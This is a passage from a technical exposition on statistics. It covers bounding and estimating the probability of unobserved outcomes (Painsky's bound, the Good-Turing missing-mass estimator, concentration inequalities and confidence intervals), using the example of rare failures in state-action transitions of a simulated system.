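Painsky's bound is nearly tight at 1,000 samples, even though its proof uses several inequalities. Painsky tests this with m equally likely outcomes. If any outcome is unseen, the most likely unseen outcome has probability 1/m, and the chance that at least one is unseen has an exact formula. With 129 outcomes and 1,000 samples, this chance is 5.2%, so any fixed bound below 1/129, or 0.00775, would fail with probability greater than δ. Painsky's bound is less than 1% above this limit.

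### The same number by counting

A shorter argument leads to the same bound. Pick a value ε. At most 1/ε successors can have probability ε or more, since otherwise their probabilities would sum to more than 1. Each of these is missing from the sample with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. The chance that any of them is missing is therefore at most (1/ε)(1 − ε)^n, and setting this equal to δ gives

(1/ε)(1 − ε)^n = δ.

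For the example, the solution is ε = 0.0078. This agrees exactly with the theorem, because at the best r the value q in Painsky's formula equals the bound, and the formula reduces to this equation. Ashok and colleagues count successors in the same way, but they must assume a value for p_min, whereas this method uses the bound instead.

The argument also avoids the selection problem, because the set of successors with probability ε or more is fixed before sampling starts, even though nobody knows its members. Only the set of missing successors depends on the data. The analyst in effect applies the Bonferroni correction to 1/ε successors, or 128 in the example. If a pair is known to have fewer than 128 possible successors, the ordinary correction gives a smaller upper bound. Painsky also offers a numerical method for when the number of possible successors, k, is known. Its bound is close to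 that of the ordinary correction when k is small and approaches the general bound as k grows.

Bounding every unseen successor at once requires more data than bounding one. To lower the bound to 0.003, the analyst needs 2,931 samples instead of 1,000.

The analyst may also check the bound after every sample, as with a single named failure. For a successor with probability p, the bound can be wrong only if the successor is still unobserved when the bound first falls below p. By the equation above, the chance of this is less than δ × p. The probabilities of all successors sum to 1, so these chances add up to less than δ.

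The argument depends on that property, and some kinds of record lack it. If each run of a machine can set off several alarms, the alarm probabilities may sum to more than 1. Colombi and colleagues study records of this kind, such as lists of the mutations in each patient's tumour. They prove that if the number of categories has no limit, no bound based on n and δ alone is valid. This is because if a run sets off S alarms on average, up to S/ε kinds of alarm can have probability ε or more, and S can be arbitrarily large. They therefore use a small part of δ to bound S from the data. If S were known to be 5, the bound after 1,000 runs would be 0.0092. They applied their method to four types of cancer and found that any mutation not yet seen occurs in less than 5% of patients, and in the largest data set, on breast cancer, in about 1% or less.

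### Intervals for the successors that did appear

An interval MDP also needs intervals for the observed successors. The preprint proposes splitting δ into one part for the unseen outcomes and one for the observed ones. It then divides the second part by n, on the grounds that a sample of size n contains at most n different outcomes.

This division brings back the selection error, because the data determine which outcomes appear. Suppose a billion outcomes are equally likely and half of δ goes to the observed ones. Each outcome seen once in 1,000 samples then gets a lower limit of 0.0000000125, more than ten times its true probability. The preprint's simulations still achieved the stated confidence, presumably because they used far fewer outcomes. Dividing by k instead of n avoids the problem but requires knowing k.

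Painsky's bound needs only one share of δ to cover all the unseen successors of a state-action pair. In the model with 1,000 states and four actions, assigning half of each pair's share to its unseen successors gives a bound of 0.016, compared with 0.018 from dividing δ over all four million state-action-successor combinations. The improvement is small because the analyst still has to divide δ among 4,000 pairs.

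### Tests on simulated and real data

Painsky compared the bounds on six simulated distributions with 1,000 samples each. Four were uneven (Zipf's law, in which a few outcomes are common and most are rare, and the geometric, negative binomial and beta-binomial distributions). The other two were the uniform distribution and the worst case used to test how tight the bound is. As k grew, the corrected rule of three kept rising, while Painsky's bound stayed the same and maintained its stated confidence level. Painsky also computed the lowest fixed bound that someone who knew the true distribution could state. It was almost equal to Painsky's bound in the worst case, but it can be much lower for some other distributions because Painsky's bound must hold for all of them.

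The real data were English word frequencies from film and television subtitles, bacteria from the forearms of six people, and the 1,000 most common surnames in the 2000 United States census. Painsky treated each full data set as the truth and drew random samples from it. The new bound was lower than the corrected rule of three on every data set, especially for small samples. For the bacteria, which belonged to 182 species-level groups, the formulas give 0.057 for the new bound and 0.082 for the corrected rule with 100 samples, and 0.0078 and 0.0082 with 1,000. In a small sample, ε is larger, so fewer outcomes can have probability ε or more. With 100 samples, the new bound has to allow for only 18 of them.

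Painsky's main example uses a New Zealand Ministry of Health report of 58 new cases of cancer among Māori women under 30 in 2006. The report distinguished 75 types of cancer, of which 37 occurred in this group and 38 did not. The corrected rule of three limits each missing type to 12.6% of cases, and Painsky's bound limits it to 8.9%. About a fifth of this improvement comes from removing the rule's approximation, since the exact form of the corrected bound is 11.8%. Painsky's bound also does not depend on the list of types. There are many more than 75 types of cancer, and a finer classification would raise the corrected bound for the same patients.

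### Many unlikely successors

Unseen successors can together hold most of the probability even when the bound on each one is low. Suppose that a pair has a million equally likely successors. Each has probability 0.000001, far below the bound of 0.0078, so the bound holds for each unseen one. But after 1,000 samples, at most 1,000 successors have appeared, so the next visit to the pair has at least a 99.9% chance of leading to an unseen successor.

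Adding up the separate bounds does not help, since 128 bounds of 0.0078 already sum to about 1. Painsky's formula covers the total if r = 1, because the sum in the proof is then the missing mass itself. But the resulting bound is 20, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. A useful bound on the total has to use how often the observed successors appeared, which the formula does not include.

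## Estimating the total probability of everything unobserved

In the example of a million equally likely successors, about 999 of the 1,000 samples lead to a successor that appears only once in the record. Anyone reading such a record would expect the next visit to bring another new successor. If the 1,000 samples had instead gone to ten successors, about 100 times each, a new one would be a surprise. An outcome that appears exactly once is a singleton, and the Good-Turing estimator is the proportion of singletons in the sample:

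G = (number of singletons) / n.

G estimates the missing mass, M, which is the total true probability of all outcomes absent from the sample. For the million successors, G and M are both about 0.999. Unlike the failure probability p, M depends on the sample as well as the distribution, because a different set of 1,000 samples could leave different outcomes unseen.

The method comes from wartime codebreaking. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) dates the problem to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. According to Ohannessian's *On Inference about Rare Events* (2012), the British wanted to know the odds that Germany would choose an Enigma cipher they had not yet cracked. Good published the estimator in 1953, crediting Turing, in a paper on the frequencies of animal species. Fisher, Corbet and Williams had already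 used counts of rarely seen species to learn about the unseen part of an animal population, according to *The Statistical Compass* (2026).

### Leaving out one sample at a time

Good's derivation was Bayesian, but *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) gives a shorter one. The average missing mass is the probability that the successor in sample n + 1 does not appear among the first n samples. The analyst does not have sample n + 1, but can set aside one of the n existing samples and check whether its successor is missing from the other n − 1. It is missing exactly when it is a singleton. Repeating the check for every sample gives G, the proportion whose successors are missing from the rest.

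Each check compares a sample with n − 1 others instead of n, which makes G slightly too high on average. To see by how much, take a successor with probability p. It is absent from the sample with probability (1 − p)^n, so it adds p(1 − p)^n to the average missing mass. It is a singleton with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), so it adds p(1 − p)^(n−1) to the average of G. Summing over all successors gives

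```
average of M      =  sum of p (1 − p)^n
average of G      =  sum of p (1 − p)^(n−1)
average of G − M  =  sum of p² (1 − p)^(n−1)
```

The last line is the bias, which cannot be negative. It equals 1/n times the average total probability of the singletons. That total is at most 1, so the bias lies between 0 and 1/n for every distribution.

Suppose that 1,000 samples of a state-action pair include 12 singletons. Then G = 0.012, so the analyst would expect about one in 83 further visits to lead somewhere new. The bias of G is at most 0.001. The earlier pair with 100 possible failures, each with probability 0.003, could easily produce 12 singletons, since it produces about 15 on average. For that pair, G averages 0.01491 and M averages 0.01487.

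Good's method also estimates the total probability of all outcomes that appeared exactly r times, as (r + 1)/n multiplied by the number of outcomes that appeared r + 1 times. If the record with 12 singletons also has 20 successors seen twice, the singletons have an estimated total probability of 2 × 20/1,000 = 0.04, or 0.0033 each. This is close to the true value of 0.003 in the example with 100 failures, while the observed frequency of a singleton is 0.001. Painsky (2022) derived guarantees on the worst-case error of these estimates for every r.

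The formulas also show why singletons are informative about successors that never appeared. Any successor with small p contributes almost equally to the two averages. For example, a successor with probability 1/n has a 37% chance of appearing once and a 37% chance of not appearing at all. If a pair has many such successors, the number that appeared once is a good estimate of the number that did not appear. But G does not indicate which successors are missing, how many there are or whether any of them is dangerous. A missing mass of 0.012 could be four successors with probability 0.003 each or 12,000 with probability 0.000001 each.

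The derivation requires independent samples. Repeated visits to one state-action pair of an MDP provide them, but the states along a single run do not, since each depends on the one before. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) observe in *Just Wing It* that earlier work justifies Good-Turing for such dependent data only under restrictive conditions. Separate runs are independent, and a later section applies the estimator to them.

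### How far off the estimate can be

An estimate with almost no bias can still be far off in a single sample. The usual measure of this is the mean squared error, the average of (G − M)². Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, showed that for large n it is close to

(1/n) × average of [2D/n + G(1 − G)],

where D is the number of outcomes seen exactly twice. An analyst can put the observed counts into this formula. With 12 singletons and 20 successors seen twice, it gives about 0.000052. The square root, 0.007, is the typical size of the error, so when G is 0.012 the true missing mass could easily be 0.005 or 0.019.

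The same formula also bounds the worst-case error. G(1 − G) is at most 1/4, and the average of 2D/n is at most about 1/e, so the mean squared error is at most about 0.618/n. Rajaraman and colleagues also found that a distribution with about 1.17n equally likely outcomes almost reaches this bound, with an error of 0.608/n. A year later, Acharya, Bao and colleagues proved in *Improved Bounds for Minimax Risk of Estimating Missing Mass* that no distribution gives an error larger than 0.608/n, apart from terms that become negligible as n grows. For n = 1,000, the typical error in the worst case is about 0.025. The missing mass is then about 0.43, so the estimate is still quite good.

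In the worst case, no estimator's typical error can be more than about 3% smaller than Good-Turing's. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that every estimator has a mean squared error of at least 0.25/n for some distribution. Their argument uses one common outcome and spreads the remaining probability over so many others that the ones in the sample account for almost none of it. The missing mass is then almost equal to the probability of not getting the common outcome, so estimating it is as hard as estimating the bias of a coin. Acharya and colleagues raised the bound to 0.570/n, which gives the 3% figure, by studying distributions whose outcomes are all equally likely.

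### Newer estimators

There is more room for improvement if the analyst knows something about the distribution, or if the estimator adapts to it. *Generalized Good-Turing Improves Missing Mass Estimation* (Painsky, 2023) proposes one estimator for when the maximum number of outcomes is known and another for when it isn't. The first has a much better guarantee than earlier results, which did not take the number of outcomes into account. The second also improves on Good-Turing's guarantee, but the limit of 0.570/n means that for large n it can reduce the worst-case squared error by at most 6%.

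Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, start from an exact formula. Let f_k be the average number of outcomes seen exactly k times, and let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. Then

average of M = f_1/C(n, 1) − f_2/C(n, 2) + f_3/C(n, 3) − … + R.

The series ends at k = n. Its first term, f_1/n, is the average of G. The size of the remainder R is the sum of p^(n+1) over all outcomes, which is tiny unless one outcome has nearly all the probability. Apart from R, the average missing mass depends only on how often the observed outcomes appear. Dropping R and replacing each f_k with the number of outcomes that appear exactly k times in the sample gives an almost unbiased estimator. In the paper's experiments, its bias was thousands of orders of magnitude smaller than Good-Turing's, but its mean squared error was about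 the same, because nearly all of the error comes from random variation between samples.

Lee and Böhme then look for estimators with lower variance. The average missing mass can be written in many equivalent ways, and each gives a different estimator. A genetic algorithm repeatedly alters these formulas and keeps the ones with the lowest estimated error for the sample at hand. In tests on six distributions over 200 outcomes, the squared error was on average 74% of Good-Turing's with 100 samples, 77% with 200 and 84% with 400, which makes the typical error roughly a tenth smaller. Each search took about seven minutes.

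The gain depends on the distribution. With 100 samples from the most uneven of the six, the new estimators had a slightly larger average error than Good-Turing, though they did better with more samples. A formula found for that distribution also performed badly when all outcomes were equally likely.

*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) estimates the missing mass, the total probability of all unseen outcomes, from samples of about ten. Samples of this size are common when researchers ask a language model the same question repeatedly to see whether its answers agree. The method first estimates how many outcomes are unseen. It then looks for a value m such that, if the missing mass is m and is spread evenly over the unseen outcomes, the formula for the average missing mass returns m. In the paper's small-sample tests, this method was more accurate than several alternatives.

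### One isolated failure

In the running example, *working* appears 1,000 times and nothing else appears. There are no singletons, so G = 0. The result would be the same for a pair with 20 ordinary successors that each appeared about 50 times. Yet a failure with probability 0.001 is absent from 37% of samples of this size. If it is the only rare successor, there are three possible results:

| Times the failure occurs in 1,000 samples | Chance | Good-Turing estimate | True missing mass |
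|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 37% | 0 | 0.001 |
| Once | 37% | 0.001 | 0 |
| Twice or more | 26% | 0 | 0 |

The estimate G and the unobserved probability M both average about 0.00037, so the estimator has almost no bias. But it is wrong in 74% of tests, because it gives 0 when the failure has not been observed, and 0.001 only when the failure has been observed and nothing is missing.

The mean squared error does not show the problem. The typical error is about 0.0009, far below the worst case of 0.025, and always answering 0 regardless of the data would halve the squared error. Putting the observed counts into the error formula does not help either, because no successors were seen once or twice and the formula therefore gives an error of 0.

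Singletons are informative only if the unseen successors are about as rare as some that did appear. In the example with 100 failures, the failures that occurred once indicated the probability of those that did not occur. But there may be no other successor about as rare as a single catastrophic failure, and the frequencies of ordinary successors do not indicate how likely that failure is.

The newer estimators do no better on this record. With a single successor in the sample, the only fixed point of McCabe and Huang's method is 0. Lee and Böhme's search requires an estimate of the number of unseen outcomes. This estimate is the square of the number of singletons divided by twice the number of outcomes seen twice, which is 0/0 here. Their almost unbiased estimator gives −1 for the 1,000 samples and would give +1 for 1,001, because one outcome has nearly all the probability. If *working* has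 probability 0.999, the remainder R that the estimator drops is about 0.37, which is too large to ignore.

Ohannessian compares Good-Turing with trivial estimators, which depend only on n. If the number of possible outcomes is finite, always estimating 1/n gives as good a guarantee on the bias as Good-Turing does for large n. By this measure, an analyst testing a machine with a fixed list of next states gains nothing by counting singletons. A safety case needs an upper bound rather than a best guess, and the confidence bounds in the next section provide one by adding a margin to G.

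### Accuracy relative to the true value

Even an absolute error of 0.001 can matter when failures are rare. If the missing mass is 0.001 and the estimate is 0, the analyst has overlooked the entire risk. A stricter test of an estimator is whether the ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass approaches 1 as the sample size n grows, which statisticians call consistency in ratio. A bias of at most 1/n does not guarantee this, because the missing mass may itself shrink as fast as 1/n.

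Ohannessian and Munther Dahleh showed in 2012 that Good-Turing is not consistent in ratio for every distribution. Their counterexample is the geometric distribution, in which each outcome is rarer than the one before by a constant factor. Suppose the factor is ten, so the probabilities are 0.9, 0.09, 0.009, 0.0009 and so on. With 1,000 samples, the first three outcomes almost always appear several times. The fourth appears exactly once 37% of the time, and the later ones seldom appear.

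The average number of singletons is only 0.46, so at most 46% of samples have any, and at least 54% have none and give G = 0. The missing mass is never 0, because the list of outcomes is endless. In these samples it is usually about 0.001 or 0.0001, depending on whether the fourth outcome appeared. The same thing happens one outcome further down the list when the sample size is 10,000, and again at 100,000, so the ratio never settles at 1. Each rare outcome in this distribution is isolated in the same way as the failure in the running example.

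Good-Turing does better when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that probabilities fall slowly enough for many outcomes to be about equally rare. For example, if the probability of the i-th most common outcome is proportional to 1/i², there are on average about 22 singletons after 1,000 samples and about 690 after a million. By the formula for the mean squared error, the typical error falls from about 26% of the missing mass to about 5%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) gives a general condition, which is essentially that the ratio of the estimate to the missing mass converges to 1 if the average number of singletons grows without limit. Word frequencies have a heavy tail, which Ohannessian thinks explains the estimator's success with language. A machine with a dozen possible next states has no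 such tail, so its singletons eventually disappear.

This left open whether some other estimator could get the ratio right for every distribution. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that none can. Their proof starts with outcomes of probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It then splits every outcome after the first into a pair, with one member getting a quarter of that outcome's probability and the other three quarters. The estimator's user does not know whether the larger or the smaller member of each pair comes first.

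At certain sample sizes, there is some chance that the sample contains every outcome up to the first member of a particular pair and none after it. Such a sample could have come from a distribution with either the larger or the smaller member first, and the missing mass is 1.4 times as large in one case as in the other. An estimator depends only on the sample, so it gives the same estimate in both cases and is off by at least a sixth of the true value in one of them. Mossel and Ohannessian choose the order of each pair in turn to make the estimator inaccurate, which gives a single distribution on which it keeps failing however large the sample becomes.

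The proof guarantees only about a 0.0002 probability of such a sample, so it rules out convergence but does not show that large errors are common. For an isolated failure, they are common. A failure with probability 0.001 is often absent from 1,000 samples, as is one with probability 0.00001. When the failure is absent, the record is the same in both cases, so any estimator gives the same answer, which is off by a factor of at least ten in one of them. More samples would eventually reveal either failure, but for every n there are failures too rare to have appeared.

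An assumption about the shape of the distribution can make up for the missing information. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that an analyst who knows the distribution is geometric, but not by what factor the probabilities fall, can get the ratio right. The analyst estimates the factor from the outcomes that appeared and extrapolates to the rest. Engineers extrapolate similarly from recorded floods to higher ones, and Mossel and Ohannessian show that this also cannot work for every distribution. For the machine in the example, the analyst would have to assume some relation between the probability of *failed* and the probabilities of the ordinary successors, and could not check that assumption using a thousand visits that all led back to *working*.

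## Confidence bounds on the total unobserved probability

When all 1,000 samples lead back to *working*, the Good-Turing estimate G of the missing mass M is 0. To get a 95% upper bound from this estimate, most methods add a margin that is at least as large as M − G in at least 95% of sample sets.

Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025) note in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* that the missing mass M is neither a parameter, because it depends on which successors the sample missed, nor a statistic, because it cannot be computed from the sample alone. The 5% error rate still refers to repeated tests, in which each bound is compared with the missing mass of its own sample.

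A bound on M covers harmless unseen successors as well as failures. *NOVA* (2026), a study of the limits of discovery by AI systems, uses the same reasoning for a generator's outputs. Some of the outputs a generator has not yet produced are invalid, so the probability of all unseen outputs is an upper limit on the probability of the valid unseen ones.

### Why standard inequalities give useless margins

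M is a sum with one term per successor. The term is the successor's probability p if the sample missed it, and 0 otherwise. Many inequalities limit how far a sum of random terms deviates from its average, but most work well only if the terms are independent and similar in size. The terms of M are dependent, and their sizes are not similar.

For the pair with 100 failures of probability 0.003 each and one ordinary successor of probability 0.7, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(S ln(1/δ)/2), where S is the sum of the squared probabilities. The inequality uses only the largest value that each term of M can take. S is 0.49, nearly all of it from the ordinary successor, so the margin is 0.86 at δ = 0.05. More samples do not reduce the margin, because the formula does not include the sample size n. Yet the ordinary successor is absent from 1,000 samples with probability 0.3^1000, so its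 term is practically always 0.

Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance, which is tiny for a term that is nearly always 0. But it adds an amount proportional to the largest possible term, and in the example this amount is at least 0.7, again for any n. McDiarmid's inequality depends on how much M can change if one sample changes. If the ordinary successor had appeared only once, replacing that sample could raise M by 0.7. McAllester and Ortiz explain in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error* why these and other standard inequalities don't give a good upper limit.

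### Replacing dependent terms with independent ones

The terms are dependent because each of the n samples records exactly one successor. If one successor is missing, all n samples fall on the others, which makes each of them less likely to be missing. In the running example, *working* and *failed* cannot both be missing.

McAllester and Ortiz use a precise form of this property called negative association. Suppose the successors are split into any two groups, and that one quantity rises with the counts in the first group and another rises with the counts in the second. If the counts are negatively associated, the average of the product of any two such quantities is at most the product of their averages. The counts in a random sample are negatively associated. The terms of M are too, because each term depends only on one successor's count and never increases as that count rises.

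The analyst can therefore replace the terms with independent ones that have the same individual probabilities. The proofs limit the probability of large values of M by bounding the average of e^(λM) for positive λ, and negative association makes this average no larger than it would be under independence. Berend and Kontorovich (2012), in *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass*, describe negative association as "at least as good as independence".

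M can vary much less than its independent version. With a million equally likely successors, nearly all of the 1,000 samples lead to different ones, so M varies only through the occasional repeat. Its standard deviation is about 0.0000007, compared with about 0.00003 for the independent version. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* showed that, with n samples and about n² equally likely successors, the true variance is smaller than the independent one by a factor of order n. Skorski (2020), in *Revisiting Concentration of Missing Mass*, later stated incorrectly that the two variances agree up to a constant factor in this case. The error does not invalidate an upper bound, which is only wider than necessary.

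The terms still differ in size. Kearns and Saul addressed this with an inequality they published in 1998 for work on neural networks. A successor with probability p is missing with probability q = (1 − p)^n. Hoeffding's method bounds the average of e^(λ × (term − its average)) by e^(λ²p²/8). The Kearns-Saul inequality replaces the 1/8 with a factor of at most 1/(4 ln(1/q)), which is small when q is close to 0. Since ln(1/q) is at least np, the exponent is at most λ²p/(4n). For the ordinary successor in the example, this reduces the coefficient of λ² from 0.061 to 0.000175.

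The rest of the proof is short. For independent terms, the averages multiply, so the exponents add up. The probabilities p sum to 1, and the total exponent is λ²/(4n) for any number of successors. By Markov's inequality, the chance that M exceeds its average by ε or more is then at most e^(λ²/(4n) − λε). Choosing λ = 2nε makes this as small as possible and gives

chance that M exceeds its average by ε ≤ e^(−nε²).

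Berend and Kontorovich could not complete the proof that Kearns and Saul had sketched for their inequality. They found no other proof in the literature, so they wrote their own.

### The first theorems

McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, proved the first confidence bound for the missing mass in 2000. They separated the successors with probability above 1/n from the rest. Replacing one sample changes the total probability of the missing successors in the less likely group by at most 2/n, so McDiarmid's inequality works for that group. A separate calculation covers the likelier successors, which are seldom missing. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

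M ≤ G + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/n).

At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.29. McAllester and Schapire also give a two-sided bound, but its margin at 1,000 samples is above 2, which is uninformative because missing mass cannot exceed 1. That margin falls below 1 at about 5,800 samples.

The 2000 proof implies that M exceeds its average by at most 0.19 in the example. In 2003, McAllester and Ortiz reduced this margin to √(ln(1/δ)/n), or 0.055, by proving the e^(−nε²) bound. Berend and Kontorovich obtained the same upper limit with the simpler proof above. They also improved the bound on the chance that M falls short of its average by ε, from e^(−1.36nε²) to e^(−1.92nε²). This second bound is needed only for a lower limit on M.

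### A bound the analyst can compute

The average of M depends on the unknown distribution, so the analyst has to replace it with something observable. G will do, because its average is never below that of M. Replacing one sample changes the number of singletons by at most 2 and G by at most 2/n, so McDiarmid's inequality works for G. Giving half of δ to each random step leads to

```
M             ≤  average of M + √(ln(2/δ)/n)      fails with probability at most δ/2
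average of M  ≤  average of G                     always true
average of G  ≤  G + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n)               fails with probability at most δ/2
```

and therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ,

M ≤ G + (1 + √2) × √(ln(2/δ)/n).

For 1,000 samples, the margin is 0.147, about half of McAllester and Schapire's. The record with 12 singletons gives an upper bound of 0.159, although the pair that typically produces such a record has a missing mass of about 0.015. When every sample leads back to *working*, the bound is 0.147, about fifty times the rule-of-three bound of 0.003. Halving the margin requires four times as many samples, and reducing it to 0.003 requires about 2.4 million.

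The rule of three also bounds the total here if, before the test, the analyst defined everything other than *working* as a single event. The Good-Turing bound is for systems where the analyst cannot list the ordinary successors in advance.

Part of the margin comes from the proof, but most of the rest is unavoidable. With about 1,170 equally likely successors, the difference between G and M is close to normally distributed, with a typical size of 0.025, so M exceeds G by more than 0.04 in about 5% of samples. Any fixed margin that works for every distribution must therefore be at least about 0.04 at n = 1,000, and this limit also shrinks only as 1/√n. NOVA still quotes an error of order 1/√n as the standard guarantee for the estimator.

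A wide bound is enough for some purposes. *Good-UCB*, an algorithm in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012), searches for interesting items by sending requests to several sources, called experts. For each expert, it computes an upper confidence bound on the probability of interesting items still to be found, and it sends the next request to the expert with the highest bound. If it used the estimate alone, an expert that was unlucky at the start could have an estimate of 0 and receive no more requests. Only the order of the bounds matters for this search, whereas a safety case depends on their size.

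### When the number of successors is limited

Suppose the analyst knows that the pair has at most k possible successors. If the missing mass is ε or more, then some set of successors has total probability at least ε and is entirely absent from the sample. For any one such set, this happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below e^(−nε). There are at most 2^k sets, so the chance that it happens for any of them is at most 2^k × e^(−nε). Setting this equal to δ gives

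M ≤ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

For k = 10, the bound is 0.0099, about a fifteenth of the Good-Turing margin, and it falls to 0.003 with 3,300 samples. Bounding each unseen successor separately gives a much higher total than 0.0099. With ten possible successors, each separate bound is 0.0053, so the bounds for nine unseen successors add up to 0.048.

The analyst can refine the bound by dividing δ equally among the possible numbers of missing successors, from one to nine. If one of the ten successors is missing, there are ten possible missing sets and the bound is 0.0075; if five are missing, there are 252 possible sets and the bound is 0.0107. These bounds hold simultaneously, so the analyst can choose which one applies after seeing the record.

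Neither formula uses the singletons. At n = 1,000, the simpler one is below the Good-Turing bound for up to about 200 possible successors, even if G is 0. With more successors, the k ln 2 term can make it larger than the Good-Turing bound.

The rate here is 1/n rather than 1/√n because at most k successors can have probability near 1/n. Much likelier successors almost always appear in the sample, so they rarely affect M. A successor with probability 1/n is missing from about 37% of samples and adds 1/n to M when it is missing. If there are m such successors, M varies from sample to sample by roughly √m/n. This variation can be of order 1/√n when the number of successors is unlimited, since m can then be as large as n, but it is at most of order √k/n when there are at most k successors. In that case the average of M is also at most about k/(2.7n), because each successor contributes at most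 about 1/(2.7n) to it.

Skorski discusses an earlier paper that claimed a tail bound of order e^(−cnε), with c a constant, which would give a 1/n rate for any k. The proof moves probability between successors and assumes that negative association survives the change. Skorski found that the argument for this step relies on independent samples, but the modified samples are dependent. The bound also cannot hold for every distribution, because with n equally likely successors the standard deviation of M is about 0.3/√n, and deviations of that size are common however large n is.

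### Margins that depend on the distribution

Most systems lie between these extremes. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* gives a margin that adapts to them. With probability at least 1 − δ,

M ≤ average of M + 2√(K₂ ln(1/δ))/n + ln(1/δ)/n,

where K₂ is essentially the average number of successors that appear at least twice. If there are only k successors, K₂ is at most k, and the margin shrinks as 1/n. For any distribution K₂ is at most about 0.3n, which gives back the rate of 1/√n.

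The margin over the average of M was 0.055 for every distribution. For the pair with 100 failures, K₂ is about 81 and the new margin is 0.034. If the probability of the i-th most common successor is proportional to 1/i², K₂ is about 22 and the margin is 0.019. For the running example, with one ordinary successor and one very rare failure, the margin is 0.0065.

Skorski tightened this result slightly. His version implies that the last term, ln(1/δ)/n, is unnecessary if K₂ is at least ln(1/δ). In a test with four outcomes and ten samples, his method made the exponent in the tail bound about five times larger.

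K₂ can overestimate how much M varies, because it includes very common successors that are never missing in practice. For the 1/i² distribution, the variance in the formula is about six times the true variance of M when n is large, which makes the margin about 2.5 times too wide. For distributions with lighter tails, the excess can grow without limit. Mourtada (2026), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, describes such a distribution with d successors, where half have probability about 1/d each and the rest are each half as likely as the one before. Over a wide range of sample sizes, the typical missing mass is about 1/n, but the margin is about √d/n.

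Mourtada's own theorem removes this excess. With probability at least 1 − δ, for δ below 1/e,

M ≤ 3e × (average of M after n/224 samples) + 2,600e × ln(1/δ)/n.

The theorem also covers successors that appeared but whose observed frequency is at most a quarter of their true probability. A learned model badly underestimates the probabilities of these transitions.

The part that depends on δ now shrinks as 1/n for every distribution. The theorem multiplies the average of M by 3e, or about 8, instead of adding a margin to it, so it is consistent with the 0.04 limit on a fixed margin. For a system whose average missing mass is negligible, the older theorem requires about ln(1/δ)/ε² samples to limit M to roughly ε, and Mourtada's requires a constant times ln(1/δ)/ε. For ε = 0.003 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ)/ε² is about 333,000 and ln(1/δ)/ε is about 1,000.

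The constant cancels the advantage at any practical sample size. The last term in Mourtada's theorem is 21 with 1,000 samples and falls to 0.003 at about 7 million. It becomes smaller than √(ln(1/δ)/n) only after about 150 million samples. The theorem describes how the missing mass behaves as n grows, but it doesn't give a usable bound at 1,000 samples.

Mourtada also shows when a term of order ln(1/δ)/n is necessary. If a set of successors has total probability ε, the sample misses the whole set with probability (1 − ε)^n, and when it does, M is at least ε. The rule of three rests on the same argument, so a bound on the total cannot generally be lower than a bound on one named failure. The exception is a distribution with a gap, such as a pair with exactly 20 successors, each with probability 0.05. M is then either 0 or at least 0.05, and about 120 samples are enough to make it 0 with 95%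 confidence. To rely on this, the analyst must already know that no rarer successor exists.

Favaro and Naulet, in *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*, proved a bound that an analyst can compute without knowing K₂ or the average of M. Its margin is of order √C/n plus terms of order (ln n)/n, where C is the number of different successors in the sample. Chang and colleagues give the formula with all its constants. At n = 1,000 and C = 10, the margin is 0.183, which is larger than the other bound's 0.147, but it becomes the smaller of the two after about 1,600 samples.

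The table compares the bounds for a record without singletons, so that G = 0:

| Bound, δ = 0.05 | Value at n = 1,000 | Samples needed for 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| One failure named in advance | 0.0030 | 1,000 |
| All unseen successors together, at most 10 possible | 0.0099 | 3,300 |
| Favaro and Naulet, 10 different successors in the sample | 0.183 | 70,000 |
| Good-Turing with the assembled margin | 0.147 | 2.4 million |
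| McAllester and Schapire | 0.29 | 9.5 million |

Knowing that only ten successors are possible reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of about twenty, compared with having observed ten without knowing whether others exist.

### Approximate intervals and how often they fail

Other intervals rely on the approximate distribution of G − M in large samples. They are much narrower, but nothing guarantees their confidence level at a given n. Chang and colleagues compared several of them by simulation.

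The normal interval, at 95% confidence, is G ± 1.96 × √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where N₁ is the number of singletons and N₂ the number of successors seen exactly twice. With 12 singletons and 20 successors seen twice, the interval is 0.012 ± 0.014, so its upper end is 0.026 instead of 0.159. If the sample has no successors of either type, the interval shrinks to the single value 0. The textbook interval for a failure that never occurred has the same defect.

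The Poisson interval treats N₁ as a count of rare events and applies the standard confidence limits for such a count. It always has positive width, even when there are no singletons. In that case its upper end is 3.7/n, or 0.0037 for n = 1,000, which is also the two-sided upper bound for one named failure that was never observed. The one-sided version gives 3/n, known as the rule of three.

Chang and colleagues propose the heuristic interval, which is the Poisson interval when √(N₁ + 2N₂) is below 2 and the normal interval otherwise. They chose the threshold of 2 by trial and left open which value is best.

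They drew 5,000 samples for each setting from three families of distributions. In the first family, where all outcomes are equally likely, the normal and heuristic intervals did very well and the Poisson interval usually did worse. For heavy-tailed distributions, the coverage of the normal interval (how often it contains the true value) approached 95% as the sample size grew, and did so sooner for heavier tails.

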